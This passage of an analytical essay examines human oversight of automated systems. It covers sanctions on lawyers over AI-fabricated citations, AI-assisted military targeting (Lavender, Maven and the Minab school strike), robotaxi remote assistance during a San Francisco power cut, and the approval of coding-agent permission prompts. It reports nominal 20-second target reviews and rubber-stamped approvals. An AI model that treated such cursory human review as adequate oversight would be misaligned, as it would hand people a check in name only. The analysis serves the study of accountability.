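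Lawyers rarely escape responsibility by blaming subordinates. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction, With a Twist* describes a partner who blamed a contract lawyer for writing the brief and a junior lawyer for failing to supervise the contract lawyer. The court held that the partner could not delegate the duty to check a brief she signed. In an earlier Massachusetts case, a lawyer blamed an associate and two recent graduates who weren't yet qualified. ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations* reports that the judge accepted his regret but still made him pay $2,000.

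Courts disagree more about lawyers who let their names go on a filing they did not work on. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal judge in Wyoming fined lawyers who had allowed a colleague to sign for them and had never received the motions. A penalty like this can also affect how other courts view a lawyer. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* reports that one of the lawyers in the case later asked to appear before another judge, who was troubled by the episode and saw no sign that he had learned from it.

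A Kansas judge fined the lawyer who took responsibility for a false filing $5,000 and two others on the team $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct but did not fine the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and still accepted responsibility for its errors. This leniency may encourage firms to send local lawyers their briefs too late to read.

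Lawyers' honesty after their errors are discovered often affects the penalty. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Vaquill AI reports that the court might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the errors. The court also required their firm to certify its filings for two years. The appeals court that covers Texas considered a certification rule for all lawyers but decided against it.

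Most penalties are small. Vaquill AI counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000. Some of the payments were the other side's legal costs. For a lawyer on a fixed fee whose time is worth $400 an hour, checking a 27-citation brief costs $900. Financially, the check is worthwhile only if skipping it would lead to a $3,000 penalty at least 30% of the time. Heavier sanctions lower that threshold. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a New York judge, who had already imposed case-ending sanctions over a lawyer's false citations, ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them.

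### Checks that software can do

Software can now check whether every cited case exists, which leaves lawyers more time to read the cases. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a tool that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find. A match doesn't prove that a citation is correct, because some false citations point to real cases. One of the Alabama citations gave a database number that belonged to a case about an injury at sea.

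A real, correctly named case may still not support the argument. Hicks recommends reading the case carefully to catch this, using a citator (a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision) to catch outdated law, and having a lawyer who knows the client check for weak arguments. Research products made for lawyers need the same checks. In April 2026 another federal appeals court dealt with false citations from a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

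If lawyers miss a false citation, a judge may rely on it. Charlotin lists a California case from May 2026 in which both a lawyer and a judge used hallucinated material. The appeals court reversed the judgment and sent the case back.

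## Military targeting: who approves machine-generated targets

An air strike cannot be reversed, so armed forces have several people check a target before a commander approves the attack. Software now proposes targets much faster than people used to find them. Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each man a program had marked as a militant. The United States used an AI system to help strike more than 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, and missiles also hit a primary school that morning.

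### From nomination to approval

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the American targeting process, which starts with a commander's objectives. Intelligence staff then nominate targets and must confirm from all available sources that each one is still lawful. Planners work out which weapon would suit each target, a commander decides whether to attack, and a unit plans and carries out the strike. Analysts assess the damage afterwards. A military lawyer at each level of command checks that the targets are lawful.

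Planners choose *deliberate* targets, such as bases and bridges, well in advance. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, keeps a list of them that goes back decades. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that military lawyers scrutinise the list and that reviewers recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. *Dynamic* targets, such as a moving rocket launcher, appear during the fighting and leave much less time for checks.

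Planners also check whether there are civilians or protected buildings within the weapon's reach. If so, they look for a smaller weapon, a different angle or a time of day when fewer people are about. If they still expect civilian deaths, they estimate how many, and above a certain number the decision passes to a more senior commander or a minister. The threshold varies by campaign. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and obtained approval for all of them. Requiring senior approval therefore doesn't guarantee that any strike will be refused, though commanders may have proposed only the strikes they expected Rumsfeld to accept.

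When several countries fight together, each usually appoints a "red card holder", an officer who can keep its forces out of a strike that would break its own law or policy. The officer doesn't need the coalition commander's agreement to do this.

Sending the deadliest strikes to senior commanders is a form of tiered review, and it relies on the estimate of harm. If a database lists a school as a barracks, planners will expect few or no civilian deaths, and a relatively junior commander may be able to approve the strike. A strike based on such a mistake can therefore get the least senior review, just as only one radiologist reads a scan when the AI gives a cancer a low score.

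### Command responsibility

On paper, armies have a clear rule about who answers for a decision. A US Army commander can delegate authority but remains responsible for everything the unit does or fails to do. A commander who fails in this responsibility may receive a reprimand or lose the command.

Criminal liability is narrower. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a military commander is liable for war crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets this test. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the treaty. Just Security gives a stricter test, in which the commander must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The statute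 applies that test only to civilian superiors.

Even under the broader test, command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime. Attacking civilians is generally a war crime only if it is intentional. An officer who honestly believes that a school is a naval building doesn't intend to attack a school, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Software makes this outcome more likely, because a program can introduce or repeat an error that everyone in the delegation chain believes.

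For the Iranian school strike, Just Security calls dereliction of duty a more realistic charge. Under Article 92 of the American military code, prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently failed to perform it. They wouldn't have to prove intent to hit a school, but they would have to trace the failure to a particular person. Article 92 doesn't apply to civilian officials or software companies.

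### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a program that Israel's army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Fortune (2024) repeated their claims without verifying them.

According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Before the war, the army bombed a target's home only if the target was a senior commander, and officers checked each case at length. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the practice to junior militants, and there were far too many of them for officers to check each case as they had before.

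About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged 90% of the selections correct, and the army then approved the system for general use. Longreads (2024) quotes the article as saying that officers didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or work out why the machine had chosen someone. One source spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Another source, B., told Abraham that officers checked the machine's work at first, but "at some point we relied on the automatic system" (quoted by Common Dreams).

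Officers checked that each target was a man because the armed groups had no women in these roles, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The check could catch almost no other errors. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Any man in these groups would pass the check, so for these men it was nominal review.

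At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours, so ten officers with six usable hours a day could finish in four days. At an hour each, about 100 officers would need two months without a day off. The army might not have had 100 analysts with the right training to spare, but the number is not impossibly large for a country at war. In a 2021 book, the commander of Israel's main signals intelligence unit had called people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and the army appears to have sped up the process mostly by dropping the review.

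The army also reportedly set the acceptable number of civilian deaths in advance. According to Nordot, Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 for a low-ranking militant and as many as 100 for a commander. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. With a threshold that high, few strikes on junior militants would need a more senior officer's approval.

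The Israeli military denies much of this account. In a statement published by the Guardian, it said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

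The two accounts disagree about what the software did, but both could be partly right about the review, because directives can require an independent examination that officers in practice do in 20 seconds. The military could settle how long reviews took by publishing how long analysts kept each file open, if its systems record it.

### What a 90% average leaves out

Suppose the army checked 400 names and found 40 errors. The sampling method used for legal documents gives a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of roughly 7% to 13%. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, between about 2,700 and 4,900 of them would not be militants. The sample gives a fairly good estimate of how many people were wrongly listed, but an officer can't use it to determine whether the man in a particular file is a militant.

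An average can also conceal large differences within the list. In this invented example, Lavender is right about 90% of people overall but makes most of its mistakes where the evidence is weak:

| Evidence | People marked | Correct | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30,000 | 97% | 900 |
| Weak | 7,000 | 60% | 2,800 |
| All | 37,000 | 90% | 3,700 |

An officer who approves a strike on someone in the second group has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a look at the file might well show how thin the evidence is. The officers also told Abraham that the army kept changing the score at which someone counted as a militant. When it lowered that score, the names it added had the weakest evidence, so the 90% accuracy found in an earlier sample wouldn't apply to them.

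The sample also measured only whether Lavender agreed with intelligence staff, who could be wrong too. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, laboratory results and a cancer registry later showed which women had cancer, but an army rarely gets such clear evidence about someone it has killed.

Human analysts make mistakes too, and if they were wrong about 15% of people, a program that is wrong about 10% would be an improvement. That would justify using the program to help analysts, not dropping their review. The army also used Lavender to mark far more people, so it could make more mistakes even with a lower error rate. An error rate of 15% among 1,000 targets means 150 mistakes, while 10% among 37,000 means 3,700.

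The law also applies to each attack separately. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, but Just Security notes that the duty to verify is widely accepted as binding customary law. An officer who could feasibly read the file on a target must therefore read it, even if the list as a whole is accurate on average.

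### Maven

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a map-based program that combines satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and people confirm or correct the labels. The program then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could reach a target, and a user can order the strike from the same screen.

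CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the team of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. The team could be smaller partly because separate systems had been joined up. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI, said people had been moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. But CSIS doesn't say what "performance" included, and an exercise can't show how many civilians a team would have killed by mistake.

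In Iran, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer on each because many people worked in parallel and planners had chosen many of the sites long before. In a Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month, or more than 400 a day.

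Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts differ on what it did. Albergotti wrote in March that it scanned and summarised documents, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and had once been part of it. Satellite images show that a fence separating them went up between 2013 and 2016. The school also got three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which carries a New York Times report. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building a military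 target when it passed the information to Central Command.

Tomahawk missiles hit the school during morning lessons. Just Security reports that there were three missiles and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. A later account says there were two. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

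An American analyst had recorded the change in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, The Decoder reports, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates.

Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that databases also carried more general warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the target list in the weeks before the attack, and The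 New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says analysts couldn't update everything in time.

Having many reviewers gave little protection, because they seem to have relied on the same wrong label. A lawyer who is told that a building belongs to a naval base can give sound advice on that basis without noticing the error. Estimating civilian harm wouldn't have helped much either, since planners who believed the label would have expected few civilians inside. The check most likely to catch the mistake was *target vetting*, which tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder reports that this step is optional and that it is unclear whether commanders asked for it. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

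### Old intelligence and AI

Early accounts mostly held that AI was not to blame. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target lists and missed the changes in the satellite images. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. According to Just Security, officials at the time also thought an AI targeting error was unlikely.

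By September, Pentagon investigators had named reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause of the strike on the school, along with the old intelligence and images, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises the Bloomberg investigation that revealed these findings, also lists staffing cuts as a cause, including cuts to the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

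These accounts are compatible if Maven took the wrong label from the old database. The software would then have worked as designed, as Palantir maintains, and people would have made the original mistake, as Albergotti's sources said. But officers may have trusted the label more when it came back as a recommendation from an advanced system. Just Security warns that AI may have "laundered" the old error in this way, which would be a form of automation bias. The evidence about AI's role is much weaker than the evidence that the intelligence was old, which all the accounts agree on, because it comes mainly from anonymous officials describing an unpublished review.

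David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but the approval added little protection if that person saw only the old label and Maven's recommendation.

### An unpublished inquiry

After a strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two check basic facts, such as whether the missile hit the intended target. In the third, analysts go through all the relevant intelligence to establish what happened. Cohen reports that the first two were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. Sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. One said that "the Pentagon was in damage control" and that leaders remembered an earlier Defense Intelligence Agency assessment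 that contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The agency's director later lost his job.

A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the school strike clearly needed an independent investigation and that this investigation replaced the third stage. A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept it, according to the official, because the failures went back years, involved several layers of the military and needed further examination.

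Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The Pentagon still had not released its findings on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security had earlier thought a war crimes case unlikely to succeed without evidence of intent or of a specific warning to commanders about the building. The bypassed warnings seem to have been about old data in general, so they strengthen a case for dereliction more than one for command responsibility.

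The delay also affects other strikes, because a stale database can contain many similar mistakes and finding one is a good reason to look for others. But Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews, even though the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran.

### Directive 3000.09

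The best-known Pentagon policy on human control of weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must also test these weapons under realistic conditions, train their operators and give them controls they can readily understand.

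The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development begins and again before the military uses them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some autonomous ones, such as operator-supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles.

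The directive covers only weapons, so a program that only recommends targets falls outside it. At Minab, officers reportedly prepared the coordinates and the missiles flew to them. Under the directive, the Tomahawk would therefore have counted as a semi-autonomous weapon at most, however little time anyone had spent checking the target. The directive's strictest review applies to machines that attack without a person's decision. It sets no conditions for a person who approves hundreds of machine recommendations, and no minimum time per decision.

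The laws of war and ordinary targeting rules still apply to Maven's users despite the gap in the directive, but they don't set a minimum time for human review either.

### Whether speed leaves time for judgement

Supporters of Maven argue that faster software gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before these tools, staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

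Whether it does depends on how commanders use the time they save. The table starts with a team that has 100 staff hours for ten targets and spends 3% of those hours on analysis. The next step is based on the generous assumption that software does all the data collection.

| | Targets | Staff hours | Analysis per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 100 | 18 minutes |
| Software, same number of targets | 10 | 100 | 10 hours |
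| Software, ten times as many targets | 100 | 100 | 1 hour |
| Software, a hundredth of the staff | 10 | 1 | 6 minutes |

With the same staff, even a tenfold increase in targets leaves more than three times as much analysis time for each. But if 20 people replace 2,000 and produce the same number of targets, each target gets a third of the old analysis time. Cukor's percentages were a rough estimate, so the exact times mean little. Still, supporters who cite both the smaller team and the extra time for judgement as arguments for Maven need to show how much of each the military has chosen.

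Some evidence suggests that commanders prefer more targets. An Israeli source quoted in The Conversation's *Gaza war* recalled that when targets ran out, "They really shouted at us." Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that American systems mainly generate as many targets as possible, and that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review them. Nobody outside the military can check his claim about review time for Iran, because the public record doesn't show how long American reviewers spent on each target there.

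*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at early use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against the assumption that better information automatically protects civilians, though it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, because other things may have changed at the same time.

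Lack of time is a poor excuse for what happened at Minab. The school was a fixed building whose appearance had changed about a decade earlier. If comparing old and new images took half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about four days for 20 analysts. The United States could have made time for these checks because it started the war.

Software could also do much of this work. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that it could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag doubtful sites for people to examine. Militaries would then be using the software's speed to find reasons not to strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools, "so they don't get them".

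## Robotaxis: remote staff answering a whole fleet

A robotaxi makes nearly all its driving decisions itself and, like a junior in Garicano's hierarchy model, refers only uncertain cases to a person for advice. In February 2026 Waymo, the leading American operator, had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. This works well when the cars need help at different times. But on 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many cars stopped at intersections to wait for a response.

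### Advice and remote driving

When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to a pool of assistants, and software routes the request to someone trained to handle that kind. The assistant might confirm what the car has seen or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software decides whether to follow the advice and controls the steering and brakes throughout. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares the job to that of a dispatcher advising a human driver.

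In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers the vehicle from a distance and can drive only one at a time. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that a simulated freight company needed about one remote driver for every two trucks to keep the average wait below 20 minutes. That ratio depends on trucks standing idle between trips.

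Remote assistants can still cause dangerous driving, although the companies say their vehicles ignore unsafe advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The assistant and the software were supposed to catch each other's mistakes, but both failed to do so in this case.

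### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. Four of the replies show how much the job varies:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | Typical shift | Staff on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for leaving fast roads | 9 hours | About 70 |
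| Tesla | Texas, California | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | 7.5 hours of active work | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 7.75 hours, with a break every 75 minutes | Not given |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | 12 hours | Not given |

Waymo's figures work out to about 43 cars per assistant, although some of those cars are parked or charging. The company was providing 400,000 trips a week. Seventy assistants who were on duty at all times and never idle could give each trip an average of 1 minute 46 seconds.

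Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of that time the cars use. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo replied that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers, and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The ratio may have changed since February, when Waymo operated in six cities. By September it was operating in 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

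About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence, good English and a clean driving record, and Waymo trains them in American road rules. Only its most senior assistants, all in the United States, deal with collisions and the police. Markey objects that many of the assistants in the Philippines have no US licence and that signals take longer to reach them, 250 milliseconds against 150 for those in the United States. The first objection is stronger, because an extra tenth of a second matters little when an assistant needs several seconds to answer and the car is still driving itself.

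Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in November 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and that its cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo's assistants each cover more than twice as many cars, but the two ratios may not be comparable, because Waymo counted its whole fleet and Cruise may have counted only the cars in service.

### The fan-out formula

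Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles one person can serve *fan-out*. Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood calculated it from two times. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a vehicle can work well without attention, and *interaction time* (IT) is how long a person then spends helping it:

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT

If a car needs one minute of help after every 40 minutes of independent driving, one person can serve (40 + 1)/1 = 41 cars. By Cruise's figure, its cars needed help 2% to 4% of the time, so one person could serve 25 to 50 of them. With 15 to 20 cars each, Cruise's assistants would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time.

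The formula assumes that the cars take turns perfectly. In practice, two cars may need help in the same minute, or the assistant may not notice a request immediately. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied operators controlling several drones, therefore added waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If the average wait is one minute, the limit falls from 41 cars per assistant to 40/2 + 1 = 21. A standard queueing model with random timing gives a similar answer. It predicts an average wait of about 50 seconds with 21 cars and more than four and a half minutes with 41.

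*Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested operators who guided automated vehicles past road works, with one to four requests at once. As the number of requests grew, operators missed more of them and left vehicles unattended for longer. With four requests, some operators coped much better than others. Operators neglected vehicles less when they used path planning than when they had to specify a trajectory.

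A problem that hits every car at once has a much larger effect. If it cuts neglect time from 40 minutes to four, the basic formula allows only (4 + 1)/1 = 5 cars per person. A company that still has one assistant for every 41 cars can then help each car only once every 41 minutes. In that time, the car drives for four minutes, waits for 36 and gets help for one.

Sharing assistants across a fleet evens out random peaks, but it can't solve the problem of requests rising across the whole fleet at once, because no part of the fleet has spare assistants. Anaesthesiologists have the same difficulty when several operations start together. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates 19,072 remote operators for a fully automated United States, far too few to handle 147,000 simultaneous requests.

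### The San Francisco power cut

The December power cut began with a fire at an electricity substation and affected nearly a third of the city. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. As designed, they treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it could cross, and waited for a reply.

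At first this caused few problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and assistants took longer to answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55, nearly six hours after the first lights failed. It let riders finish trips in progress.

With the example times from the previous section, 829 cars would normally need about 20 assistants, but 166 during the surge, more than twice the 70 that Waymo later reported having on duty worldwide. Even if all 70 had served only this city, each car would have waited about seven minutes between four-minute drives. The real times are not public and the cars were not all there at once, so this is only a rough estimate of the shortage.

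Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. Some stops were due to ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted, so a two-minute pause counts the same as an hour spent blocking a street.

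*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

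Waymo's emergency hotline was overloaded too. City dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual, called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, before the power cut that Waymo described as a "novel challenge". Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls that June without getting an effective response.

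According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called the December events an "operational management failure". The description fits, because dark traffic lights were a known problem and Waymo chose both the number of assistants and the rule that a car must wait for them. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, pointed out in a post for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each assistant deals with one car at a time.

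### Asking fewer questions

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there cross more readily and send fewer questions. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved training for hotline staff and begun to sort problems by urgency, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo declined to give its ratio of assistants to cars or to say when it could respond faster.

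Reducing the number of questions can help more than hiring. In the example, if the 829 cars drove for eight minutes between questions instead of four, they would need 92 assistants instead of 166. But people would then check fewer crossings when the streets are most unusual. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days. Dropping them adds little risk if assistants nearly always approved the crossing, but could lead to deaths if assistants often stopped a car from making a mistake. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often an assistant's answer changed what the car did.

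The new setting also covers only power cuts. San Francisco's agencies are more worried about a major earthquake, which could damage roads, start fires and disrupt communications at the same time. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over without a connection, but after an earthquake many of them might need to stop on the same streets.

### Rules for remote staff

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that there was no federal standard for remote assistance as of March 2026, and that Senator Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles finished new rules that spring. Remote drivers need a permit, while remote assistants need only a driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous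 Vehicles* (2026). Companies must be able to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* states that the department can limit a company's fleet size when safety requires it.

State senator Dave Cortese proposed a minimum ratio of remote workers to vehicles in SB 1246. The original bill required one worker for every three vehicles, and a May 2026 version required one for every five passenger vehicles, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. At one to five, a fleet of 3,000 would need 600 people on duty, more than eight times as many as Waymo had.

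*No Driver, No Oversight?*, from the office of Senator Dave Cortese, says the bill would end the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles "with no accountability". A staffing ratio is also easy to inspect, like the limit on cervical smears, and it provides spare staff for emergencies. In the example, one assistant for every five cars is exactly enough for the surge.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that a fixed ratio ignores how often vehicles ask for help. This is a serious flaw, because a company with unreliable cars could meet the ratio and still leave them waiting for help, while a company that improved its cars would have to employ just as many people. Ratios can also leave staff with too little to do. An assistant with five cars that each need one minute of help in every 41 would be busy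 12% of the time, and people tend to miss events that they have waited a long time for.

SB 1246 became law in the autumn. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that robotaxi companies face fines of up to $10,000 if their cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and must provide stronger operator support from 2028. Fining the company makes sense because it decides how many people to employ, but the fines are small. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, keeping one more assistant on duty around the clock costs about $175,000 a year, about as much as 17 maximum fines.

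German law instead addresses the design of the vehicle. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) notes that the remote supervisor's task in Germany must not be time-critical. This protects passengers if nobody answers, but the car can still block an ambulance.

San Francisco wants companies to prepare emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with the city. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports a similar proposal, by Matthew Wansley and a co-author, to require emergency simulations. A regulator could simulate a citywide power cut and measure how long cars wait and how many block the road. The company could pass by hiring more assistants, running fewer cars or building cars that need help less often. The test would also need to include some unsafe crossings, because assistants could clear any backlog quickly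 by approving every request.

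## Coding agents: permission prompts and senior sign-off

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer to build and test it. Many ask the person who gave them the task for permission before running commands that could do damage, so a developer may make hundreds of small safety decisions a day while trying to get something else done. In a 2026 study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones, and fewer than one in seven refused it.

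### A prompt for every command

An agent asked to fix a bug might read some files, edit a few, run the program's tests and install a missing component. With manual approval switched on, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files without asking but stops before it edits one or runs a command. The developer sees the proposed action and can allow it, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask about that kind again.

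Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many click through without reading. They may, but the approval rate can't show this, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. The figure also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had given Claude Code standing permission for some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

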